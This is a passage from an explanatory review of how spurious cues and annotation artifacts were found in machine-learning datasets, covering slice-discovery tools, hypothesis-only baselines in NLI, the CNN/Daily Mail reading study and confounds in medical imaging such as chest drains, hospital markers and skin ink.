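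The students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time when they saw random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. The random condition is close to manual inspection because the students looked through unsorted mistakes. Domino roughly doubled their success rate compared with that condition, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The figures exclude 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers could not find enough matching photographs.

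Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of slices from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools often pick out the failures from a group that the model mostly handles well. The three students who saw each slice all agreed on its meaning in only 25% of cases and all disagreed in 30%.

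Even a correct description of a model's errors doesn't show whether a learned cue caused them. For one slice, all three students wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. The model might rely on the surroundings in which broccoli usually appears, or it might have seen too few pizzas with broccoli. Someone would have to change the background or examine the training data to find out which.

### Describing differences between texts

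The tools described so far require a trained model. Others compare collections of text directly, so a developer can use them before training. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) uses one language model to propose differences and another to check them. The first, GPT-3, could process only a little text at a time, so the program gave it five examples from each collection, chosen to represent how the collections differ, since random examples may look too much alike. The second model then checked each proposal on a larger sample.

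*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds the user's goal to the instructions and introduces a step that rewrites the proposals. The rewriting is needed because GPT-3 often produced claims about a whole collection, while the checking model could evaluate only one text at a time. A claim like "uses more slang" can be turned into a question about each text, but this doesn't work for claims like "covers a wider range of subjects". Choosing the examples carefully helps with the sampling problem that human readers face, but the proposing model still receives only a handful of texts.

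Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this limit by running every text through a language model and recording which concepts the text activates. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs. Each text gets a checklist of about 61,500 described features. To compare two collections, they subtract each feature's frequency in one from its frequency in the other.

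The researchers first tested this on film descriptions of known genres and on answers written in known tones. A language model scored each top feature as 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for the film descriptions and 0.8 for the answers.

To find correlations within one collection, the program calculates normalised pointwise mutual information for each pair of features:

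NPMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −ln P(a, b)

The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they occur only together. Suppose 10 texts in 1,000 are in Croatian and full of emojis, and another 10 have emojis but no Croatian. If a is Croatian and b is emojis, then P(a, b) = 0.01, P(a) = 0.01 and P(b) = 0.02, so the score is ln 50 / ln 100, or about 0.85. A person who read 100 random texts would see about one of the Croatian ones, but the program gives the pair a high score. The program then discards pairs with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet".

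Jiang and colleagues planted such correlations in 10 of 1,000 texts, and the program found them. A language model given the same texts and asked for unexpected correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

They also searched real web text, and a language model judged the reported pairs to be generally more strongly correlated than those from other methods. Some of the correlations were real but harmless, such as one between question-and-answer formats and software, which arose because the collection included a programming forum. There are about 1.9 billion possible pairs of features, so a person has to review the top-ranked pairs and decide which ones matter.

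In 10,000 rows of the Tülu 3 dataset, the program linked mathematics, lists and LaTeX in prompts to "hope" in answers. This led Jiang and colleagues to the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase is common enough to turn up in a small random sample, but the program also connected it with a type of prompt. A language model asked to find correlations did not find this connection. The developers of Tülu 3 had requested the phrase as a formatting instruction when they generated the data, but the researchers could not tell whether the developers wanted the trained model to repeat it.

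### Finding a hidden factor during fine-tuning

Some unintended traits, such as the attitude behind insecure code, may not match any single word or concept in the data. GRASP, which Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) present in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, looks for them in the changes that training makes to a model:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, and record the matrix of changes, ΔW, at each place where LoRA adjusts the model.
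2. Find the top singular vectors u and v of each matrix. Together they describe the single input–output pattern that accounts for the largest part of the change.
3. Discard the trained model and start again, this time removing that pattern from every gradient g, so that g becomes g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The reasoning is that a trait shared by every example pushes the model in the same direction each time, while the parts of a varied task push it in many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the overlap between the pattern they find and the true one is at least

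1 − 2m / (a√r),

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here a is the average strength of the trait, m is the size of the average task gradient, and r is the number of roughly equal components in the task. If the trait is five times as strong as the task gradient and r is 16, the bound is 0.9.

One test applied GRASP to a model trained to write insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% when incoherent answers were excluded. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, while the model still wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time, down from 93.9%. A version that located the trait from labelled answers left 3.3% of coherent answers misaligned after two passes through the data.

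In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political questions rose from 33.6% to 47.3% with ordinary training, but only to 39.7% with GRASP.

This is good evidence that the method can remove an unwanted trait without labels, but the method is less convincing as a way to audit data. Every nonzero matrix has a top singular vector, so GRASP would also return a pattern for a dataset with no unintended trait, and that pattern could be part of the task. The researchers chose three datasets that plausibly met their assumptions and did not measure how often this happens. They advise users to inspect the vectors and judge whether each represents something worth removing, but a vector is much harder to interpret than a heatmap or a sentence.

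### Whether planted cues are too easy

Most of these hit rates were measured on planted cues, which may be easier to find than natural ones. A researcher who plants a cue must be able to name it, and will usually make it strong enough for the model to learn.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on how much hit rates depend on the test. Plumb and colleagues planted weak spots by mislabelling every training image of a certain kind, such as those showing elephants with people. They tested four slice-discovery tools, including their own PlaneSpot, first with computer-generated shapes and then with COCO photographs.

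| Tool | Weak spots found, shapes | False alarms, shapes | Weak spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every tool did much worse on photographs, even under a looser standard for success. The false-alarm rates exclude tests in which a tool found nothing. There are no false-alarm rates for photographs, because a model trained on real pictures has other, unknown weaknesses, so a report that matches no planted weakness may still be right.

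Both sets of weak spots were planted, so the drop shows the effect of realistic images, not of natural cues. Plumb and colleagues say it is unclear whether natural weak spots differ from planted ones, but they found that the tools missed a larger share when a model had several weak spots or when a weak spot was more specific. A model trained on a real dataset probably has many weak spots, some of them very specific, so hit rates on natural cues may well be lower than those in the table.

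The ranking of the tools may also differ between planted weak spots and natural errors. PlaneSpot found more planted weak spots than Domino, but students who studied natural errors were right more often with Domino. This is only weak evidence, because the difference in the students' results was not statistically significant and the two studies measured different things.

Automated auditors have also found cues that nobody planted for a test. The source tag, the aeroplane padding and the phrase in Tülu 3 were all in the data already, and people looking for such cues had missed the padding. Researchers can check a find like this by altering the cue or collecting new examples, but they can't calculate what share of natural cues the tools find, because nobody has a complete list of them.

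## How annotation artifacts in language datasets were found

Researchers have found unintended cues in several language benchmarks. The best-documented discoveries date from 2016 to 2019, when researchers usually trained a separate small model for each task. Large language models have since replaced those models, and studies such as *Lost in Inference* (2024) now use the old datasets for testing. Similar patterns also appear in the data used to train assistants.

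| Dataset | Released | Problem published | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story cloze task | 2016 | February 2017 | A classifier that saw only the story endings |
| SNLI | August 2015 | March 2018 | A classifier that saw only one of two sentences |
| MultiNLI | April 2017 | March 2018 | The same classifier |
| Argument comprehension | August 2017 | June 2018 | People reading the test items that every system had solved |
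| CNN/Daily Mail | 2015 | June 2016 | People reading 100 random examples |

### Story endings

Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues designed the story cloze task to test common sense. A program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to attract a woman at work, who tells him to grow up. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one he is happy about the rejection.

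The same crowd worker wrote both endings for a story, so personal style could not reveal which was correct. Other workers read the completed stories and rated their coherence. The designers also ran nine simple baseline programs, all of which scored close to chance.

These checks missed a cue in how the endings were written. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a classifier on the endings alone, using their length and short sequences of words and characters. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and came within 2.3 points of the best system at the time. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings also had fewer pronouns and more negative words, such as "hates". A rater would not notice a difference of a quarter of a word or find a single "hates" unusual.

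Schwartz and colleagues suspect that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different frame of mind, because wrong endings share some features with deceptive writing. That is plausible, but they measured only the writing and did not test the writers' frame of mind. The case is also evidence against automated checks, since nine of them had found nothing.

### Natural language inference without the premise

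In SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs discussed under sampling, the first sentence is called the *premise* and the second the *hypothesis*. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (*entailment*), definitely false (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*).

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) reports that about 2,500 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They read the caption of a photograph and wrote one new caption for each label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MultiNLI, which used much the same method with more varied texts, including fiction and telephone speech.

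In one SNLI example, the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses are that there are at least three people on the dock (entailment), that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for them (contradiction). All three labels are reasonable, so someone reading the example would see nothing wrong with it.

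A partial-input baseline tests whether a model can find the label without doing the task:

1. Decide which part of each example to keep, such as the hypothesis.
2. Delete everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label, known as the majority class.

Since the label describes how two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should give little away. Three groups tested this independently and published between March and May 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a standard text classifier that looks at words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network, inspired partly by the work on story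 endings. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used Naive Bayes, which chooses the label y with the largest value of

P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y),

where x₁ to xₙ are the words of the hypothesis. This method ignores word order completely.

| Study | Dataset | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
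| Gururangan and colleagues | MultiNLI (two test sets) | 53.9%, 52.3% | 35.4%, 35.2% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | MultiNLI (two development sets) | 55.5%, 55.2% | 35.5%, 35.2% |
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Tsuchiya | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

By then SNLI had been public for more than two and a half years, and many teams had trained models on it. Poliak and colleagues mention an unpublished student project with the same finding about SNLI.

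SICK is an older dataset with similar scenes and vocabulary. Its makers produced the sentences with hand-written rules, and Tsuchiya suggests that this difference may explain why a classifier found cues to the labels only in SNLI. But the datasets also differ in size. SICK has 4,500 training pairs and SNLI has about 550,000, so a classifier had much less chance to learn a weak cue from SICK.

Poliak and colleagues tested their baseline on ten datasets, and it beat the majority class on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. But the baseline also reached 86.6% on SPR, against 65.4% for the majority class, and the makers of SPR generated its hypotheses from templates. Having people write hypotheses to fit a label is therefore not the only cause of these gains.

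On SPR, the baseline could use knowledge about the world to guess that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, since a model that uses such knowledge is not strictly wrong, but it still hasn't compared two sentences.

### What reading added to the statistics

The baselines showed that the hypotheses contained cues but not what they were. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they went with each label, adding 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate. They also compared sentence lengths, and inferred how the workers had written their sentences:

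- For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". They also shortened the caption. About 60% of these hypotheses had seven tokens (words or punctuation marks) or fewer, and in 8.8% every word came from the premise, against 0.2% for the other labels.
- For neutral pairs, they added a plausible detail, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason for the action. The median length was nine tokens, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 were neutral.
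- For contradictions, they used words such as "nobody" and "no", or described a different activity. "Cat" was also common, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

Reading the examples manually helped explain these patterns. Poliak and colleagues noticed that three of the ten words most typical of contradictions were about sleeping. They looked up the matching premises and saw that many described an activity, which a worker could contradict simply by writing that the person was sleeping.

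Gururangan and colleagues traced other habits of the workers to the example in SNLI's instructions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as neutral. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral pairs. Someone reading the instructions could in principle have seen this risk before the workers wrote anything, so inspecting the instructions may have been more useful than inspecting the sentences.

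Reading random examples would have been a slow way to find individual cue words. Even "nobody", the strong cue described in the sampling section, appears in only about 0.4% of SNLI's training pairs, so someone who read 300 pairs would see it about once.

In FN+, one of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues found a cue by reading sentences after word counts had failed to reveal it. The dataset's makers had replaced words in a sentence, sometimes with nonsensical results such as "That is the way the system creations". The hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline by several points, though few common words predicted the label. Poliak and colleagues read 200 sentences, 50 for each combination of true and predicted label. In the two groups whose true label was "entailed", 88% and 68% of the sentences were grammatical, compared with 38% and 20% in the "not entailed" groups.

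Others had already reported that FN+ contained many grammatical errors. The errors were easy to notice because each is visible in a single example, and people can judge the grammar of a sentence they have never seen before. Connecting the errors to the answers required a suspicious baseline score and a comparison by label. Paullada and colleagues write that, in dataset research more generally, people found many biases by using intuition and subject knowledge to design a revealing experiment. The decision to hide the premise is an example of this.

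### The word "not" in an argument dataset

The argument reasoning comprehension task asks a model to identify the unstated assumption, or *warrant*, behind an argument. One example argues that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between the warrant that other search engines do not redirect to Google, which supports the claim, and the warrant that they all do, which undermines it.

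*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the dataset and concluded that a model could not solve the task just by looking at words or phrases. Oddly, when the researchers doubled the training set by adding every argument with the opposite claim and the opposite answer, their neural models did no better than chance. In hindsight, this hinted that the models had relied on words that favoured one answer, because the additions balanced any such words.

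Ten months later, competition organisers Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) found the cue by reading test items. In *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, they looked at the 32 items, out of 444, that every competing system had answered correctly. In all of them the correct warrant contained a negation, such as "not" or "can't". In the items they read that no system had solved, the negation was in the wrong warrant. The cue arose because workers wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to make the right one, often by negating it.

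This is the clearest case in which people found an artifact by reading examples, but the competing systems had selected the examples for them. In a random sample, the pattern would have been much weaker. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, later measured it with two quantities:

- *Coverage* is the share of items in which "not" appears in only one of the two warrants. It was 64% across the dataset.
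- *Productivity* is the share of those items in which the warrant with "not" is correct. It was 61%.

Someone who read 20 random items would therefore be unlikely to notice the pattern. Only one warrant would contain "not" in about 13 of them, and that warrant would be correct in about eight of those 13.

BERT's score seemed too good to Niven and Kao. The language model, released in 2018, reached 77% in its best run, only three points below untrained people, although nobody had given it the background knowledge that the arguments seemed to require. They first looked at the items that were easy for BERT, then trained it on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, and its best score was still 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, so they concluded that cues accounted for the entire 77%.

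That sum is rough, because it adds the best runs of different models on a small test set. "Not" can't explain the result by itself, since its productivity on the test set was only 52%. Their other experiment is more convincing. As Habernal and colleagues had suggested, they added a mirrored copy of each test item, with the claim negated and the answer reversed, so any word that favoured one answer in the original favoured the other in the copy. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

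### Reading 100 news questions

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset is a strong example of the value of manual inspection. Researchers at DeepMind built it in 2015 from news articles with bullet-point summaries. A program removed one name from a bullet point, and a model had to find that name in the article. To prevent models from answering from general knowledge, another program replaced every name with a numbered marker and tried to use the same marker for every mention of the same person or thing.

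In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) hand-sorted 100 random examples from the CNN development set, then checked how many their neural network answered correctly.

| Category | Examples | Correct answers by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words appear in the article | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence in the article paraphrases the question | 41 | 39 |
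| The article contains a partial clue | 19 | 17 |
| The answer requires several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| The program linked names incorrectly | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues judged a quarter of the sample to be unanswerable or too hard for people to answer with confidence. In one case, the program had given the same organisation one marker in the question and another in the article. Only two examples required reading several sentences, although the dataset was supposed to test understanding of whole articles. Chen and colleagues concluded that models were already close to the highest score the data allowed. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a new set of questions about CNN articles, cited their finding that the older task needed only limited reasoning.

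The method worked because a person can see these faults in a single example and because the sample was random, which allows an estimate for the whole CNN development set. With only 100 examples, the margin is wide. The true share of bad questions could plausibly be from 17% to 35%, and the share of questions that need several sentences could be as high as 7%. Assigning the categories also required judgement, and the researchers did not report how often two readers agreed. But they listed the file and category of every example, so others can check their decisions.

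Sorting examples into the six categories could not show whether some property of the articles predicted the answers, but a model could. Chen and colleagues also built a simpler classifier and removed its features one at a time. When they removed the number of times each name appeared in the article, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.7%, which shows that name frequency carried information about the answer.

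### What a partial-input result proves

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a partial-input baseline scores poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI. The code A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis had B, contradiction if it had F, and neutral if it had D. Other codes worked the same way, so neither word predicted the label on its own. A model needed both sentences to use the codes, but it could then get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

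Feng and colleagues then looked for a natural equivalent. A version of BERT given only SNLI's hypotheses scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, correctly classifying about 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. The word "camera", for instance, helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. They call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a person. That is debatable, since people often smile at cameras, so the noun carries some real information about the scene.

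Feng and colleagues also write that "a human inspection of individual examples cannot catch artifacts", because artifacts are visible only in aggregate. This is true of most of the cues in SNLI, but not of all artifacts. Anyone who opened Feng and colleagues' modified dataset would notice the code words at once, and the bad grammar in FN+ was visible in single sentences.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) shows another way in which a low hypothesis-only score can mislead. The dataset consists of examples designed to fool trained models. In the second and third rounds of collection, hypothesis-only models scored about 42%, but models that saw both sentences scored only about 43%, so the low baseline did not mean that models were making good use of the premise.

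A high score from a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't show that ordinary models use the same cues, because the classifier never sees the premise. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. This suggests that they used the same cues, though the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

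Tsuchiya tested this more directly by training two neural networks on complete pairs and then replacing every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. The networks still scored 54% and 49%, so they had learned to rely partly on the hypothesis. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), however, reports that the accuracy of BERT and two newer models on MultiNLI fell to about 35% without the premise, the same as always choosing the most common label. But these models had never trained on examples without a premise, so they may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. They may still use cues when both sentences are present.

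Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, kept both the premise and the hypothesis but edited the premise. They started with examples that a simple or partial-input model had answered correctly, since these were likely to contain artifacts. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, but in the premise she was in a green field. They rewrote the premise to place her in the Sahara, which changed the correct answer from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer contradiction and be wrong.

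They edited 300 SNLI examples in this way, and another 300 from a related task. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had trained on the original data, got about 73% of the SNLI edits right, compared with 91% of ordinary test examples. It had clearly learned to use the premise, but on the 50 examples where the answer changed from neutral to entailment, it was right only about 42% of the time, a rough figure given the small sample. This is probably because neutral hypotheses contain the kinds of added detail that the model had learned to associate with the neutral label.

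Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a sign that a model might ignore the context, but does not prove that it does. The evidence fits this, and also suggests that a model can use the context and still rely on the cue. A high score is useful to someone checking training data because it shows that the data contain a cue that any model trained on them could learn.

### Catching artifacts while people write

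Artifacts are hard to remove once a dataset exists. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word in neutral and entailed pairs, making it a new cue. They suggest changing the workers' instructions, or using a program to flag overused strategies as the workers write.

Better instructions for writers may reduce artifacts. Writers for COPA, an earlier test of common sense, had instructions to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues' style classifier, built for story endings, scored only 53.2% on COPA, close to chance, though COPA is also much smaller than the story dataset. However, *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which workers produced biased examples despite instructions.

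They built a system called VAIDA that gives workers feedback on each sentence before they submit it:

1. The worker reads a premise and writes a hypothesis for each label.
2. A program scores each example on seven properties, such as vocabulary, overlap between the two sentences, and how often its phrases occur with each label.
3. The worker sees a red, yellow or green light for each property, with the suspect words highlighted, and an estimate of whether a reviewer will accept the example.
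4. The worker can revise the hypothesis by hand or ask the program to suggest replacement words.
5. A reviewer sees how the example would affect the whole dataset, then accepts, changes or rejects it.

Workers create aggregate cues without noticing because each sentence they write, such as one containing "sleeping", looks sensible on its own. The program can address this by comparing each new sentence with all the sentences already in the dataset.

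In a user study, Arunkumar and colleagues found 45.8% fewer artifacts in the examples, and workers reported less effort and frustration. The performance of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 on the new examples fell by 31.3%, 22.5% and 15.0% respectively. These results are promising, but harder examples do not necessarily contain fewer artifacts, and Arunkumar and colleagues warn that examples written to fool a model can introduce new ones. The program also measures only the properties its designers chose, a limit it shares with the nine baselines that missed the cue in the story endings.

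## How confounds in medical imaging datasets were found

Most of the cues in the language datasets came from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. In medical imaging, cues usually come from how hospitals work: who gets a scan, which machine takes it, and what doctors have already done for the patient. Many of these cues are visible in the image, so manual inspection should be more likely to find them than it was to find the cues in SNLI.

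Most of the studies below report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

### Chest drains and the expert eye

The strongest case for having experts view the images comes from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. In *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner reviewed about 700 images from this collection and another of arm X-rays. She found that many of the ChestX-ray14 labels did not match the images. A subtler problem involved pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Many of the patients with this label already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A classifier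 could score well by detecting the tube, but it would then fail untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and three colleagues later measured how a classifier's detection of pneumothorax differed between patients with and without a chest drain. The AUC was 0.94 in patients with a drain and 0.77 in patients without one.

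Looking at the images worked because chest drains were common and visible in a single image. Even if only half of the pneumothorax images had contained a drain, someone who looked at five of them would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Expertise also mattered, because a layperson would see a thin pale line, while a radiologist would know it was a tube that doctors insert after diagnosing the pneumothorax. But looking at the images only raised a suspicion. The dataset did not record which patients had drains, so a radiologist had to label the images by hand before anyone could test whether a model relied on them.

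### Hospitals as a cue for disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found a confound by testing a network on X-rays from a hospital outside its training data. They had trained it on X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one and about 1% of those from the other, so predicting from the institution alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 at the third. A network could also tell the two institutions apart almost perfectly, and heatmaps showed that it relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left and right.

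When Zech and colleagues selected the training images so that both institutions had the same rate of pneumonia, the drop in performance at the third hospital disappeared. A developer could therefore have spotted the danger by comparing the two institutions' pneumonia rates, without opening an image. Someone who looked at the images would have seen the markers, but these appear on X-rays everywhere and give no obvious reason for concern.

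During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) showed that models trained on such data learned to recognise the source, as Zhang, Griner and colleagues recount in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023). The models also used the lead markers in the images. Others tried to solve the problem by cropping the images to the lungs, but cues remained in the lung tissue.

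Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, credit manual inspection with discovering both the chest drains and the marks on the COVID-19 X-rays. That description fits the drains better than the marks. DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on outside data and used heatmaps to see what the models relied on, so they inspected images only after the heatmaps had highlighted suspicious areas.

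Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) found a cruder version of the same mistake in their review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some of the studies took their comparison images from a dataset of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could succeed by telling adults from children. Roberts and colleagues caught the problem by checking where the images came from. This is probably the most embarrassing case for the developers, because they could have done the same, or asked any radiologist to look at the images and recognise the small children's chests.

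### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they remove it. Julia Winkler and colleagues (2019), writing in *JAMA Dermatology*, suspected that a melanoma classifier might have learned to associate the ink with cancer. They tested it on images of the same 130 moles with and without markings. The classifier labeled 16% of the harmless moles as melanoma without markings and 54% with them. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images, the share fell to 3%.

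The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports 40% more false positives, apparently from this experiment. The rate actually rose by about 40 percentage points, so false positives more than tripled.

The ink is as easy to see as the ruler in the first section, but knowledge of how dermatologists work led to the discovery. Photographing the same mole with and without ink was a better test than comparing marked moles with unmarked ones, because doctors mark the moles that worry them, and those may look more dangerous even without the ink.

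### Race, diet and the scanner

Other information in medical images is invisible even to specialists, so manual inspection cannot reveal it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The networks predicted race very accurately, although clinical experts could not. The networks still succeeded on X-rays that the researchers had filtered until a person could hardly tell what the image showed.

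In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict deliberately absurd targets, namely whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks reached AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knees presumably do not show what people eat, so the images probably contain traces of the clinic, the equipment and the patient's background, all of which can correlate with diet. The experiment is useful because nobody would take its results at face value, whereas a similar AUC for a plausible target, such as future joint pain, might have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

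Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, found that even scanners of the same model leave recognisable traces. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The four scanners they examined differed in laser energy, sensor noise and faulty sensors. On two of them, the faults produced rings and streaks that an expert could see in the images.

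They then corrected these visible faults and trained a network to identify which of the two scanners had produced an image. It scored a perfect AUC of 1.0, so the corrected images still differed by scanner. On patches only 3 millimetres wide, it scored 0.98 with images taken at several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with images taken at one wavelength.

Bender and colleagues varied the correlation between scanner and disease in images of 295 people, about half of whom had narrowed arteries in their legs. Networks trained on data with no correlation treated both scanners alike. Bias appeared at a correlation of 0.25. If each scanner were used for the same number of people and half of all the people were ill, that correlation would mean an illness rate of 62.5% on one scanner and 37.5% on the other. A gap of that size could easily arise when two hospitals pool their data. At a correlation of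 1, the predictions depended entirely on the scanner. The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so two identical units might differ less.

### Hiding the organ

Researchers have also designed tests for medical images that don't require anyone to suspect a particular cue first. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the part of the image that a doctor would need and checked whether a network could still make the diagnosis. This test is a visual counterpart of the hypothesis-only baseline.

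Researchers blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays, either along their outline or with a larger rectangle. Networks trained and tested on images with the rectangle still reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. Networks trained on whole images also did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs.

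A radiology resident with five years' experience tried the same task. Of 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. This was only one reader and a small sample, but the gap between the resident and the networks is large. A tool that highlights influential regions explained some of the networks' success. For enlarged hearts, it highlighted pacemakers, which are easy to see and have an understandable link to heart disease. In other cases it highlighted the edges of the image, and Sourget and colleagues could not explain why.

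Their second task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and at how much of it is taken up by a central hollow called the cup. With the disc hidden, the networks scored 0.58 and 0.44, close to guessing, and with only the disc visible they scored 0.78. The networks therefore appeared to be using the disc, as doctors do, and a developer would probably have stopped checking at that point.

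Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area only in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The score of the network trained on discs jumped to 1.0. It had apparently learned that a large disc means glaucoma, although disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. The network's accuracy had not revealed this, and a heatmap highlighting the disc would have been reassuring. Clinicians may not have caught it either, because they too tend to overdiagnose glaucoma in eyes with large discs.

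### Shortcut detectives

Zhang and colleagues looked for two specific cues, sharpness and contrast, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software. A radiologist can see that one image is sharper than another, but would have to compare many images by diagnosis to notice a pattern. Zhang and colleagues instead trained networks, which they call shortcut detectives, to do the comparison:

1. Take 46,894 normal chest X-rays and split them at random into two groups.
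2. Change the sharpness (or contrast) of one group, and train a network to tell the groups apart. Since nobody in either group is ill, it can't use signs of disease.
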